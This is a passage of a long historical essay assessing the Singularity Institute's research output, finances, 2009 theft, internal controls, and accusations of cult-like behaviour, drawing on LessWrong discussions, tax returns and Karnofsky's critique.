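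Sotala's readers had a better objection, that much of the Oxford work had nothing to do with extinction. One of the Oxford philosophers, for example, had written about John Locke's answer to a puzzle about sight and touch. Someone else saw "some hits and some misses" for existential risk among the institute's past hires. A donor who cared only about AI would have to ignore much of the Oxford total, including the cognitive enhancement paper.

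Sotala also left the Sequences out of the publication count. He thought their million or so words might have more influence than all the papers from both institutes, but he couldn't measure that influence. He credited the Singularity Institute with LessWrong too, which had drawn more than a million unique visitors by the end of 2010. He found it hard to say which institute deserved his money, though Oxford's achievements seemed "a lot more impressive overall".

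Muehlhauser didn't dispute this. In the comments he said he knew of no other philosophy institute that had ever published so much original and important work so quickly. He thought the two institutes complemented each other.

### What academics thought

When Muehlhauser became executive director in November 2011, he invited questions on LessWrong. A user called quartz asked how he would deal with the institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor", and claimed that essentially no academics believed it was doing high-quality research. Quartz wanted to have a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI in fifteen years' time, to keep beside the standard works on causality and computation.

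In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser at first took the question to be about journals. After quartz explained, he said the textbook sounded wonderful and agreed that the institute and others would have to do more research to get there. He didn't name any academic who thought highly of the research so far.

The claim was too strong if quartz meant the institute's ideas. Russell and Norvig had cited Yudkowsky, and Bostrom and other Oxford researchers wrote papers with the institute's people. The claim was probably close to the truth about technical research, partly because there was so little of it for an academic to have an opinion about.

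Muehlhauser credited the Summit with bringing in the philosopher David Chalmers, who had also been a visitor at the Oxford institute. Chalmers's two papers on the Singularity show that a leading philosopher thought the argument was worth examining, but a donor couldn't tell from them whether he thought the Singularity Institute could solve the problem.

The institute had mixed relations with people trying to build AGI. Moshe Looks had told developers to listen to Yudkowsky, but Goertzel, the institute's former director of research, publicly attacked its "Scary Idea" in 2010.

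### Kruel's interviews

From 2011 to 2013, Alexander Kruel sent a set of questions to researchers in AI and related fields and published their answers. LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* lists more than 25 participants, including Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of AI; Hector Levesque, a logician; Alan Bundy, who worked on automated reasoning; and John Laird, who built models of human thinking.

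*XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reprints some of the questions. Kruel asked people to name the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of an AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. He told them to assume that no catastrophe would interrupt progress. He also asked how much harder it would be to go beyond that level.

The answers gave the Singularity Institute's critics some support. IIIM, Kristinn Thórisson's institute in Iceland, published a notice, *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI*, about his interview and Laird's. It says the two men had helped to dispel "some concerns and misconceptions" about AI, and that experts believed there were limits to what AI could do.

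LessWrong users argued about whether the series was fair. One version of the site's page about the series described it as "unreflective" and poorly thought out, and criticized Kruel for taking no care to avoid wording that could make researchers start out with "maximum disdain" for the topic. Another passage noted that people could suggest improvements before the interviews began and at any time afterwards.

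The complaint about wording has some merit, but a more basic problem is that the respondents chose whether to reply. Researchers who thought the subject was silly could simply not reply, and so could those who were worried but didn't want to say so in public. The interviews are useful as a record of what particular experts thought, but they can't show what share of the field agreed with the institute. They were also about the danger from AI in general, which a researcher could take seriously without having read anything by Yudkowsky.

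### Journals and blogs

Muehlhauser had once agreed with the critics. In March 2011, before he became an intern at the institute, he wrote a LessWrong post urging it to publish in mainstream journals. He thought this would make it more credible, win over some donors, save it from answering the same questions repeatedly, and help other researchers join in. The next month he moved to the Bay Area, began to change his mind, and then wrote another post advising the opposite.

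His new reasons were practical. More people read Yudkowsky's blog posts than read most journals. Much of the work on an article is adjusting it after the main ideas are on paper. Reviewers tend to dislike things that sound weird, and publication takes four months to two years.

Muehlhauser's model was the Polymath Project. In 2009 the mathematician Tim Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, posted an unsolved problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. In 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 comments and solved a harder problem than the one he had set. Muehlhauser said the institute had already done much the same, though more slowly, when Yudkowsky posted open problems in decision theory and readers proposed solutions.

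The comparison is weak because Gowers was already famous and other mathematicians could check whether the solution was correct. Outsiders had no such way to judge the progress on LessWrong, and the people best placed to judge it were mostly taking part.

Some supporters also said the field had no journals of its own. This was true, but its authors could publish in other fields' journals. The *AI risk bibliography draft* on LessWrong lists a 2001 article on the ethics and regulation of AI, published in *Information, Communication & Society*, and Bostrom's 2002 article on human extinction, published in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Oxford's 22 articles are further evidence that editors would accept unusual subjects.

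The institute was inconsistent about academic publishing. In February 2011, staff told Karnofsky that trying to publish in traditional academic journals was one of the ways they were challenging themselves. By November, their new director, Muehlhauser, was saying that most of what they published should be blog posts and working papers. Yet when a reader warned that the institute would seem to lack rigour until it published credible documents, he replied that he couldn't agree more and that he talked about this almost non-stop with his colleagues.

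### Dangerous knowledge

The staff had also told Karnofsky that publishing what they knew about building AGI could be dangerous. Muehlhauser compared the institute to a scientist who creates an airborne virus that could kill hundreds of millions of people and doesn't publish the recipe. If the institute really had such discoveries, keeping them secret would be the right decision.

Karnofsky answered that people with unique insight into AGI could have published harmless inventions, such as translation software. But someone could understand why an AI's goals might go wrong without being good at writing translation software. His argument is stronger against a group that hoped to build an AGI itself, as the institute did, because that would take engineers.

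Secrecy explains little of the institute's record. In the same video, Muehlhauser estimated that "30-40 papers" were waiting for somebody to write them. He said the conceptual work was done and the institute only needed more people who could write it up, and he invited strangers to email him about helping. If he was right, the main obstacle was a shortage of writers.

The institute had also been quite open about its AGI work. It publicly announced Flare as a tool that would help an AI change its own code. According to Sotala, it provided the initial funding for OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI, and sponsored students to work on it in 2008 and 2009. Fear of helping rivals can't explain why the staff published so little in the years when the institute was paying for public code, though they may have become more cautious later.

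### Recruits and credentials

Muehlhauser defended the essays by saying that they attracted people and money. He estimated that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story was responsible for a fifth to a quarter of the money raised in the summer of 2011, which he hadn't expected. It had also brought in several valuable people.

The publication list gives this defence some support. Many of its 2013 authors were new, and some had been active on LessWrong. Alex Mennen, who commented under Sotala's comparison in 2011, co-wrote a working paper on predicting AGI two years later. A charity without university backing would probably not have found such people through journals alone. However, finding them this way meant that its best-known researcher spent most of his time for several years on work other than research.

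Muehlhauser said the institute didn't need people to have a PhD and didn't care whether they worked at Princeton or a community college. When a reader asked whether Muehlhauser's quick rise from intern to director might look bad, he answered that hard work and competence mattered more than length of service.

Yudkowsky was partly right. Nobody had a degree in Friendly AI, and a doctorate in machine learning wouldn't have shown that its holder could foresee the behaviour of a superhuman machine. But a degree is also evidence to outsiders that experts have examined someone's work and found it competent. Without one, he needed other evidence of competence, most obviously published technical work. The institute couldn't easily ask donors to disregard its lack of papers as well as his lack of a degree.

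### More papers in 2012 and 2013

Output rose from 3 items on the list for 2011 to 8 for 2012 and 22 for 2013. On a stricter count of peer-reviewed work, which excludes the computing and philosophy conferences, the institute's research fellows and outside research associates published five pieces in all the years up to 2011 and eight in 2012 alone.

Most of the eight papers didn't come from long-serving staff. Associates wrote four, and Sotala wrote or co-wrote three more. The institute hired Sotala only in late 2012, so he had probably done most of that work before he joined. Shulman wrote the remaining paper with Bostrom.

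Almost all the growth in 2013 was in self-published work, which rose from 2 items to 18. Work in journals, books and conference proceedings fell from 6 items to 4, although two of the 18 self-published items later appeared in journals. The three book chapters were due in 2012 but came out late, which supports Muehlhauser's complaint about delays.

The subject matter changed more than the number of outside publications. Earlier papers were mostly philosophy and forecasting, but many of the 2013 reports are mathematics. Several deal with how a machine can keep its goal while rewriting itself, a problem the staff had described to Karnofsky in 2011. One draft, by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and two others, is about how a logical system can assign probabilities to statements about its own truth. Mathematicians could check this work for mistakes even if they doubted it would make an AI safer.

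In 2011 Kruel asked what the institute would tell someone as good as Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, who offered to work on Friendly AI for free. Muehlhauser listed several open problems, such as how an AI could keep a consistent goal when its basic concepts change. He said the institute wanted to explain them in full technical detail but lacked the researchers and money. It made some progress on this in 2013. But that October, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that he still needed to describe "a bunch of open problems" as quickly as possible, and might put the first draft on Facebook.

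## Was its money well looked after?

In the spring of 2011 Brandon Reinhart went through the institute's public tax returns for 2002 to 2009. He found that it usually took in more than it spent and that it depended on a few rich donors. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009.

### What a tax return shows

Most American charities must file a Form 990 every year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. They use it to report their income, spending, assets and officers' pay, and to describe their main programmes. The institute filed a shorter version, Form 990-EZ, for 2002 to 2004 and for 2008.

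A recent return shows what a donor can learn from the form. The front page of MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), which covers 2024, lists revenue of $1,534,913 and net assets of $15,242,215. Spending was about $6.5 million, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in the news organization ProPublica's charity database. MIRI therefore spent more than four times its income that year and had to draw on its savings. The form doesn't show whether the work was worth the money.

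The charts on that page begin in 2010, after the years Reinhart studied. He downloaded the older returns from GuideStar and the Foundation Center. At least one total from those years has some support elsewhere. The 2009 income in Kaj Sotala's comparison with Oxford is within $4,000 of the gross receipts figure Amy Willey emailed to Karnofsky.

### An outsider reads the accounts

When he began, Reinhart had no connection with the institute and had never given it money. He had promised on LessWrong to pay for someone to attend its short course on rationality, and he wanted to know whether to give more. Gwern had suggested this kind of exercise in a post about Girl Scout cookies. Reinhart posted the first draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), on 25 April and asked for corrections.

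Reinhart found that the Institute was not losing money and did not live on many small donations, though he had expected both. Donations had grown since 2006, mainly because of a few people. In 2007 Peter Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, which together made up most of the year's donations.

In the draft he warned that the institute would have to cut its services if it lost any major donor. The danger remained in February 2011, when Thiel's gifts over the previous year still made up between a third and a half of the institute's income, but Reinhart saw signs that the range of donors was widening. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists both Thiel's foundation and Jaan Tallinn among the donors who have each given at least $500,000 since 2000.

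Relying on a few donors isn't bad management in itself, but it made savings more important, and the institute had less than a year's spending in the bank. Reinhart advised it to build up a full year's reserve and consider moving somewhere cheaper. A reader defended the Bay Area because the donors were there. He pointed out that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had moved from Florida to San Francisco and was receiving multi-million-dollar gifts a year or two later. That is only one example, and Wikipedia was already famous.

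The Summit was in better shape than Reinhart had expected. The 2007 event cost $101,577, but income from tickets and sponsors kept up as costs rose, and in 2010 the Summit made a surplus. One economy that year was to serve food at a nearby restaurant instead of paying for the hotel's catering. (Reinhart dates the first Summit income to 2007 but also writes that the event was free until 2008, and he doesn't reconcile the two.)

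The institute's returns showed a surplus in every year except 2008, when it spent some of what it had saved in 2007. This is evidence of prudence, but it doesn't establish that the spending was "highly efficient", as Reinhart called it, because efficiency depends on what the money achieved. Reinhart himself asked the institute to itemize its programme costs and to tell donors more about what its researchers were doing.

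### The missing $70,179

Reinhart found two errors in the returns. One was a trivial mistake in the closing balance for 2004, which was about five dollars too low. The next year's return started from the right figure.

The other discrepancy was much larger. By Reinhart's calculation, the institute should have started 2006 with $165,284, but it reported $95,105 on its return for that year, which is $70,179 less. He noticed that the institute had described about $72,000 of programme work on its 2005 return. He concluded that it had spent this money in 2005 but had left most of it out when calculating its closing balance. He wrote that the money was not missing, because the later returns agreed with one another.

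His explanation is probably right, but the agreement between later returns does little to support it. If the institute started from the lower balance and added correctly from then on, its later figures would agree whether it had spent the $70,179 or lost it. The better evidence is that the gap comes within about $1,800 of the cost of the programmes, but only the institute's own records for 2005 could have shown whether he was right.

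Those records may have been hard to use. Michael Anissimov, who compiled a list of larger donors for the institute's website, said he went through thousands of PayPal records from several years. The institute had mixed payments for Summit tickets with donations, so he had to separate them by eye. This didn't change the totals, but a charity that can't easily tell donations from ticket sales will also find it harder to notice when something is wrong.

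### Salaries

The liveliest argument under the draft was about Yudkowsky's pay. He received grants from the institute for his AI research from 2002 to 2005, and a salary from 2006. Reinhart had guessed that he earned about $70,000, but the figure on the 2009 return was $95,550.

Reinhart at first reported a much higher figure, because the same return listed $83,934 beside a description of Yudkowsky finishing the Sequences, and he took this for an extra payment. The two figures add up to almost $180,000. One past donor called it "the worst thing I've ever learned about SIAI".

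Yudkowsky answered that he had received only his normal salary. The $83,934 was the cost of a programme, and a Form 990 can list the same dollars both as a programme cost and as somebody's pay. Reinhart corrected the draft the same day and apologized. Another reader, who had never donated, partly because he assumed the institute paid high salaries, sent it $10 to punish himself for his bias.

Even $95,550 seemed too high to Yudkowsky. He recalled that Paychex, the payroll company, had paid his January 2010 salary early, so that it counted towards 2009. Reinhart gave the increase over 2008 as 7.8 percent, which puts the 2008 figure at about $88,600. If the $95,550 was thirteen monthly payments, each was $7,350, and twelve would come to $88,200. That is close to the 2008 figure, which would mean that Yudkowsky had no raise in 2009.

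Reinhart pointed out that the 2010 return should then show only eleven monthly payments. Those would come to about $80,900, and in February 2011 the staff told Karnofsky that Yudkowsky earned about $80,000. The similarity may be a coincidence, but the payroll error would also explain it.

People disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's salary was reasonable. Reinhart thought he could earn a fair amount more as a software developer. One reader estimated that after taxes and the employer's costs, Yudkowsky had about $50,000 to live on, in one of the most expensive parts of the country. Michael Vassar's pay that year was lower, at about $52,000 before tax, and one reader thought he wasn't paying himself enough.

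A harsher critic, less concerned with the market rate, thought Yudkowsky should accept less pay because he asked other people to give up part of their income on the grounds that a little more money might help to save the world. This is a complaint about sincerity, and it would apply to almost anyone who works for a charity and could live on less. It doesn't suggest that the institute was careless with donors' money.

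Another reader proposed that Yudkowsky work half-time as an ordinary programmer, to show what his skills were worth. Others replied that a programmer's wage wouldn't measure the value of work on Friendly AI. They were right, but donors still had no measure of that value, which had been Karnofsky's difficulty too.

The returns show no sign that anyone enriched themselves. Officers' total pay jumped in 2006 and then fell steadily, while the institute ran more programmes. Reinhart decided to donate more than he had pledged, once he had settled on an amount his wife would accept. He wrote that he couldn't hide his new belief that the institute deserved support. Someone looking for reasons to give may be too quick to call a $70,179 gap a clerical error, but Reinhart also published the figures, so others could check his judgement.

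### The theft

On its 2009 tax return, the institute reported that a contractor had misappropriated $118,803. The loss equaled about 22 percent of that year's $541,080 budget and was more than the total cost of the 2007 Summit. If the budget figure doesn't already include the theft, the loss turned a surplus of about $87,000 into a deficit of about $32,000.

Commenters under Reinhart's posts supplied most of what the public knew in 2011. One commenter familiar with the institute's arrangements said the contractor had needed access to the accounts to do the job. As far as he knew, nobody else had the same access, and the controls on it were plainly not good enough.

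Vassar told supporters about the theft by email in December 2009. One recipient couldn't remember whether the email had gone only to donors or to the whole mailing list. He recalled Vassar writing that someone had taken advantage of the institute's trust, that he couldn't say much while legal action was pending, and that people could write to him with questions.

The police had arrested a suspect that month. According to a police notice that someone quoted on LessWrong, the charges were embezzlement, larceny and conspiracy, and the loss was $51,000, less than half the amount on the tax return. The simplest explanation is that the institute later discovered more thefts, as the reader who found the notice assumed. The notice may also have covered only part of the case, since a conspiracy needs at least two people.

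Luke Muehlhauser gave the institute's later account in July 2012, writing in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that "two former employees" had stolen the money. Earlier that year the institute had won stipulated judgments against both, meaning that each agreed to a court order to repay everything they had taken. By July it had recovered several thousand dollars, probably less than a tenth of the loss.

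Muehlhauser didn't explain why the account had changed from one contractor to two former employees, or what had happened to the criminal charges. In 2011 a commenter had written that the institute chose to press charges rather than sue because it wanted a reputation that would deter anyone else from trying. On its 2009 return, however, the institute had mentioned a suit for restitution.

### New controls

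By May 2011 only the president and the chief operating officer could move money, according to the commenters. Board members could check the bank accounts online at any time, and they reviewed the transactions at their monthly meetings. The board had largely changed, and three of its five members were now major donors, who had good reason to watch the finances closely.

The institute also merged its bank accounts so there were fewer to watch. By July 2012, Muehlhauser wrote, at least three staff members checked them regularly, as did a treasurer from outside the staff and board.

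These were sensible changes, and the treasurer was perhaps the most useful, because he or she had no colleagues' mistakes to cover up. They were also cheap, since an organization of four people can ask a board member to read the bank statements every month without raising any money. The institute could have done this before 2009, and somebody would probably then have noticed the theft before it reached a fifth of the budget.

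### Bad management or bad luck

Holden Karnofsky judged the institute more harshly in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, writing that a theft so large relative to the budget shouldn't happen in such a small organization and that it represented "a major failure of hiring and/or internal controls". He gave the theft as one of several reasons to doubt the institute's general competence.

Some LessWrong readers thought the loss of more than $100,000 was worse for this charity than it would have been for another. The institute claimed to teach a way of thinking that helps with ordinary goals as well as with AI, and one reader took the loss as a sign that the institute's own thinking had failed.

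Another reader, worried about secrets, argued that stealing code isn't much harder than stealing money from a bank account, and that a group studying AGI should protect its work as carefully as a laboratory protects dangerous germs. Someone replied that one failure of controls is evidence of future ones, but that Yudkowsky's research was separate from the rest of the institute and that people more often accused him of being too secretive. The theft is therefore better evidence about the office than about the research, and there was little research to steal.

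The institute's defenders thought such thefts were common and that most charities kept quiet about them. Muehlhauser said he had inside knowledge of very few charities but knew of one that had lost more and told nobody. A board member recalled that the board had discussed the likely damage to its reputation and decided to report the theft anyway. He had read that a typical embezzler steals from several charities before one accepts the embarrassment and prosecutes.

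The institute deserves some credit for reporting the theft, though less than it first seems. By 2009 Form 990 already asked charities whether they had discovered a significant diversion of their assets, so the institute could not honestly have left the theft off its return. But it also emailed its supporters within weeks and went to the police, which it didn't have to do.

Even if such thefts were as common as the defenders said, this one would still be evidence of bad management, because badly run charities surely give thieves more opportunities and so suffer more thefts. The defenders' argument is more useful as a warning against comparing the institute with other charities on their public records. A donor who switched to a charity with no reported theft might have chosen one that had hidden its own.

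Muehlhauser's other remarks support Karnofsky's reading. In the comments under Karnofsky's post in 2012, he listed recent improvements and wrote that the institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function", so it had presumably not reached that level in 2009. The theft is best seen as a failure of management, and the institute later fixed the weakness that had allowed it.

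### What donors could find out

Critics differed in how much they wanted the institute to disclose. One LessWrong reader suspected it of hiding facts out of embarrassment and asked it to publish the police report, the contractor's name and the contract. Karnofsky asked only for a clear, authorized statement of what had happened and regular updates on the case, and accepted that the institute might have to leave out some details.

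| Question | What the institute or its associates had made public by July 2012 |
|---|---|
| How large was the loss? | $118,803 |
| Who was responsible? | A contractor, on the tax return; two former employees, in Muehlhauser's reply |
| How did they do it? | The contractor had access to the accounts; nothing on the method or how long it went on |
| What happened in court? | Judgments for the full amount; nothing on how the criminal case ended |
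| How much came back? | Several thousand dollars |
| What would prevent another theft? | Fewer accounts, with more people checking them |

The first critic went too far in asking for the accused person's name and contract before a trial. A charity has good reasons to withhold both, and donors don't need either to judge its controls. Karnofsky's request was reasonable. Muehlhauser agreed that Karnofsky was right to be concerned, and met about half of the request in two short paragraphs of a very long post. Donors learned where the case stood and what had changed, but not how the money had left the accounts or whether anyone had checked the people involved before hiring them.

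Muehlhauser's statement was also late, coming two and a half years after the arrest and two months after Karnofsky complained. The institute had to be careful while the case was open, as Vassar had told supporters, but it could have posted a short notice on its website in 2010 with the amount and the new controls. Instead, anyone who hadn't received Vassar's email had to find a line in a tax return or ask on LessWrong.

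The institute paid an outside accountant to prepare its tax returns, but it still had no independent audit of its books. A reader described the theft to a friend who was studying accounting, and the friend said he would never give to a charity without an outside audit. Yudkowsky replied that audits were expensive, that charities normally began them when donations reached $2 million a year, and that the institute had recently passed an audit by the IRS.

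Passing an IRS audit is mainly evidence that a charity has obeyed the tax rules. A donor worried about theft would also want to know whether someone could take money unnoticed. Muehlhauser said he was hiring a bookkeeper to get the accounts ready for an auditor. He promised to spend any gift marked "CPA audit" only on the bookkeeper and the audit.

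## Did it behave like a cult?

Dale Carrico called the institute's supporters Robot Cultists mostly because of what they believed. But people who worry that a group is a cult usually fear that it controls its members' lives, punishes dissent, deceives recruits or makes it hard to leave. Outsiders could look for evidence of each of these, though most of the evidence concerns LessWrong and Yudkowsky rather than the institute's office.

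### What newcomers noticed

In March 2012 a LessWrong user pointed out that Google suggested the word "cult" when someone typed "less wrong c" or "singularity institute c". He knew of nobody who seriously argued that LessWrong was a cult, but he asked whether newcomers had got that impression and what the site could do about it.

Google's search suggestions are poor evidence that the institute behaved like a cult. As one commenter explained, cautious people often search for a name together with "scam" to reassure themselves. Google then suggests the same search to others, who click on it out of curiosity, and their clicks keep the suggestion appearing. Some people may also have been looking for Yudkowsky's essays about cults.

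The newcomers' answers are more useful. One had found LessWrong a week earlier and strongly suspected a cult. His suspicion faded once he read the arguments, but he doubted many people would take the time to do so. Others disliked vocabulary such as "litany" and "Bayesian Conspiracy", though they could see it was partly a joke. One said people quoted "Eliezer" as if he had only one name, "like Prince or Jesus". According to the site's introduction, some people considered the Sequences the most important work they had ever read.

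A supporter listed features that the institute and LessWrong shared with cults. Core members lived in one house, followers had to learn new concepts, and the institute asked for an unusually large share of people's income to prevent an apocalypse. These features explain why people were suspicious, but none of them shows that anyone was harmed.

A few comments were about conduct. A long-standing contributor said that more and more people thought they had a duty to sacrifice their lives to building a Friendly AI. He said that in Yudkowsky's place he would "run screaming in the other direction". Alexander Kruel asked whether anyone really made such sacrifices, and one commenter answered that he had given up some very important relationships to move to California, though he didn't say that anyone had pressed him to.

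Wei Dai spent about a week at the institute's house for a decision theory workshop. He noticed that his values shifted because the people around him were so altruistic, and mostly shifted back after he left. This can happen in any close group, and a controlling group would have tried to stop him from drifting away.

Some readers hated the discussion. One began his reply with "AAAAARRRGH!" and said that even raising the subject did harm. Another answered that this tirade against a polite question had given him a significantly worse impression of the group.

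### The deleted post

The most damaging episode began in July 2010, when a LessWrong contributor called Roko posted an argument suggesting that even a benevolent future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't done all they could to bring it about. Expecting punishment would make such people work harder now. Somebody who had never heard the argument couldn't respond to the threat, so merely reading about it might put a person at risk.

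Yudkowsky replied angrily, deleted the post and banned discussion of it on the site. The ban lasted for years and made the idea, now known as "Roko's basilisk", much more famous than the post alone would have. In 2014 the online magazine *Slate* called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time.

Many readers never saw the post and had to decide whether to trust those who had. One reader was willing to take Yudkowsky's word that it was dangerous, because Yudkowsky knew far more about AI. Another told people to stop reading about the subject even if they thought they could handle it, adding "Trust me on this". He put part of his warning in a simple cipher.

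Other readers were appalled. In August a fairly new commenter under *Existential Risk and Public Relations* called the affair an "extreme PR disaster". He thought strangers who read about it would have to conclude that there was "some loony cult thing going on here", unless they also saw a great deal of the site's better work. Roko had left by then, and the commenter blamed the abuse Roko had received. Another reader said the affair had made him seriously consider whether Yudkowsky had gone crazy.

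Some people objected to the reasoning behind the deletion. One reader replied that if the worry was that the post made an unfriendly AI slightly more likely, nobody could tell whether the effect was positive or negative. He said that deleting it also made LessWrong look like "a bunch of paranoid nutjobs", which might hurt the cause more, and warned that the same excuse could justify almost anything.

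Roko's imagined machine threatens harm to change what people do beforehand, and one protester tried much the same method on Yudkowsky. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, a user says he had promised to raise the risk of human extinction by 0.0001 percent whenever Yudkowsky censored something on the site. With seven billion people alive, each increase would mean 7,000 expected deaths. When Yudkowsky removed another post, the user claimed to have carried out the threat within 20 minutes, though nobody could check whether he had done anything. The user denied that this was blackmail, comparing it to a law that changes people's incentives.

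Yudkowsky later said he had never believed Roko's argument was correct. He said he had been shocked that Roko would immediately publish an idea he thought was harmful, and had wanted to stop people from looking for a version that worked. He also admitted that he had handled it badly. His explanation fits what readers reported in 2010, when he called the post dangerous, but for a long time he left them to guess what he meant.

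Website owners often delete posts, but this deletion looked cultish because insiders claimed to have knowledge too dangerous for other members and asked them to accept the leader's judgement. The secrecy was real, but within weeks people were publishing criticism on Yudkowsky's own site.

People kept joking about whether it was a cult after the argument had ended. In *open thread october 27 31 2013* (2013), a reader wondered how likely it was that LessWrong had brainwashed him, and asked, "Am I going to burn in counter factual hell for even asking?" Someone offered him a homemade checklist whose first item was whether he had signed up for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them.

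### Richard Loosemore's ban

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who taught at Wells College in New York State, made the harshest accusation of cultish behaviour. In a comment under Karnofsky's 2012 post, he called the institute "a cult-like community in which dissent is ruthlessly suppressed".

Loosemore says he argued in 2005 and 2006 that the institute was wrong to assume that future machines would be driven by utility functions. He thought this design was probably too unstable to produce even human-level intelligence, and that another kind of motivation might make machines both stable and safe. He says that Yudkowsky, who controlled the SL4 mailing list, responded with a series of attacks, banned him from the list, and told the other members to stop discussing him. He also says the ban came just after he offered to let an outside expert settle their dispute.

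That dispute was about psychology. In a well-known experiment, people read about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and concerned about discrimination, and then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the feminist bank teller, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

Yudkowsky had used the experiment as an example of a systematic error in human reasoning. Loosemore (2006) disputed this in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, arguing that in ordinary conversation people would probably take "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, in which case their answer makes sense. More generally, he thought such apparent mistakes might come from mental habits that people can't think without.

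In *Re*, a message to the list that August, Yudkowsky (2006) replied that experimenters had ruled out the conversational explanation many times. Loosemore complained that this wasn't his point. He had also admitted to getting a similar puzzle wrong. Asked which of several strings of Rs and Gs was most likely, he had compared the proportions of the letters and overlooked that one string was shorter. Yudkowsky pointed out that this was the textbook explanation of the error, and that researchers in the field already accepted that such shortcuts are often useful. When Loosemore named psychologists who he said agreed with him, Yudkowsky looked up two of them and decided that they worked on something else.

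The next day Loosemore was reposting his old messages to the list as a series of at least nine numbered parts, titled *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006).

Yudkowsky seems to have had the stronger argument about the puzzles, but being wrong about a field isn't a good reason to ban someone. The institute's side said Loosemore had been dishonest, a charge Luke Muehlhauser repeated on Facebook in 2012. According to one LessWrong reader, Yudkowsky had concluded that Loosemore was lying about being a cognitive scientist because Loosemore didn't recognize a variant of a famous experiment. The reader thought this was a poor inference, since people forget things in heated arguments and some cognitive scientists are incompetent.

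People who had been on the list in 2006 also disagreed. One remembered Yudkowsky as basically correct but thought the ban was disproportionate. Another said Yudkowsky had dismissed Loosemore as a stupid troll when Loosemore obviously wasn't one. This second member recalled that activity on the list dropped for months and that many members moved to a new list started by Ben Goertzel.

Loosemore also complained that LessWrong was still silencing him in 2012, because readers voted his comments down until the site hid them. Muehlhauser answered that the comments were still there and anyone could open them with a click. Loosemore compared the voting to members of Congress shouting until nobody can hear a colleague. The comparison is partly fair, since most visitors won't click, but anyone who wants to read a hidden comment still can, unlike a listener who missed a speech because of the shouting.

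It is still fair to criticise Yudkowsky for the ban, because he was Loosemore's main opponent and also decided that Loosemore had to go. A reader who didn't think much of either man's behaviour made the same point, saying that no honourable person would accept such power over somebody he was arguing with. The ban is weaker evidence that the institute suppressed dissent in general. Another reader noted that Yudkowsky had been more hostile to Loosemore than he usually was to critics. Muehlhauser said that Yudkowsky had suggested him as executive director even though the two had long disagreed about issues fundamental to the institute.

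### Two checklists

In 2010 two LessWrong commenters tried to settle the question with published checklists, one by Eileen Barker, a sociologist who studies new religious movements, and one by the writer Shirley Harrison. The commenters applied the lists to LessWrong, occasionally referring to the institute. The table gives their answers for Barker's six signs.

| Barker's warning sign | The accuser's answer | The defender's reply |
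|---|---|---|
| The group separates itself from society | Partly; people worried about finding a "rationalist" partner | No specific reply |
| Members depend on it for their view of reality | Yes; they trusted Yudkowsky's conclusions without following the mathematics | No specific reply |
| Others make members' important decisions | Yes; they signed up for cryonics on Yudkowsky's or Hanson's advice | Most hadn't signed up, and the site welcomed disagreement about it |
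| It draws sharp lines between "us" and "them" that nobody may question | Yes; it treated religion with contempt | People had discussed religion, and they respected the work of Robert Aumann, a religious economist |
| Its leader claims divine authority | No | No dispute |
| It is completely focused on one goal | Yes | Yes |

The accuser concluded that LessWrong was probably a cult. The defender thought two to four of the six signs applied to it, but that only the focus on a goal applied strongly.

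They differed in the same way over Harrison's eight signs. The accuser counted the Sequences as scripture and Yudkowsky's plans as a special mission. He also mentioned unpaid volunteers, and members who had to imagine a future without relatives who hadn't signed up for cryonics. The defender said that between two and six of the signs were present, none strongly, and called the point about relatives an exaggeration.

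The defender offered to give $50 to charity if Yudkowsky's salary turned out to be far above that of researchers at similar organizations. Someone noted that his 2008 pay was almost $20,000 above the median income in his town. This didn't settle the bet, because most of the town's residents weren't researchers at similar organizations.

Checklists like these do not reliably distinguish cults from other committed groups. A political campaign is completely focused on one goal, and medical students depend on their teachers for their view of the human body. Harmful groups are also rare. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 small groups with an urgent cause, ten seriously mistreat their members. If a checklist fits nine of those ten but also 300 of the 990 harmless groups, a group that fits it has only about a 3 percent chance of being harmful.

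Signs that harmless groups rarely show are much better evidence of a cult. Two such signs on Harrison's list are deceptive recruitment and the misuse of funds to enrich the leaders, and even the accuser found no evidence of either. When the two men applied their lists, neither examined what happened to people who tried to leave.

### Critics and visitors

LessWrong regularly published attacks on its own founders. The record score of Karnofsky's critical post is hard to reconcile with the charge that dissent was ruthlessly suppressed. Loosemore argued that the institute's supporters had to be polite to Karnofsky because he could influence large donations.

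Jonah Sinick is a better test because he had no such influence. His post on Yudkowsky's supposed delusions of grandeur has 28 points on LessWrong, and his post on other extinction risks has 40. His later admission that he had handled the criticism badly has 50. Readers may have preferred the apology, but they upvoted the criticism too.

LessWrong readers also corrected Yudkowsky's facts in public, which a cult leader's followers don't usually do. In the 2012 thread about cults, a user called aaronsw complained that people on LessWrong were remarkably confident of their unusual views and did little to test them. His example was Yudkowsky's confidence in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. Yudkowsky replied that, by some polls, most theoretical physicists agreed with him. Another reader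 traced a figure of 58 percent to a book by the physicist Frank Tipler, which cited an unpublished survey from 1991, and pointed out that several of the famous physicists the survey counted as supporters had written things inconsistent with that view.

Visitors mostly gave favourable reports. Brandon Reinhart, who had studied the institute's tax returns, went to one of its training camps wondering whether it was a cult. He found people curious and critical, saw nobody blindly following orders and came away 95 percent confident that it wasn't one. He remained unsure partly because they might have completely fooled him.

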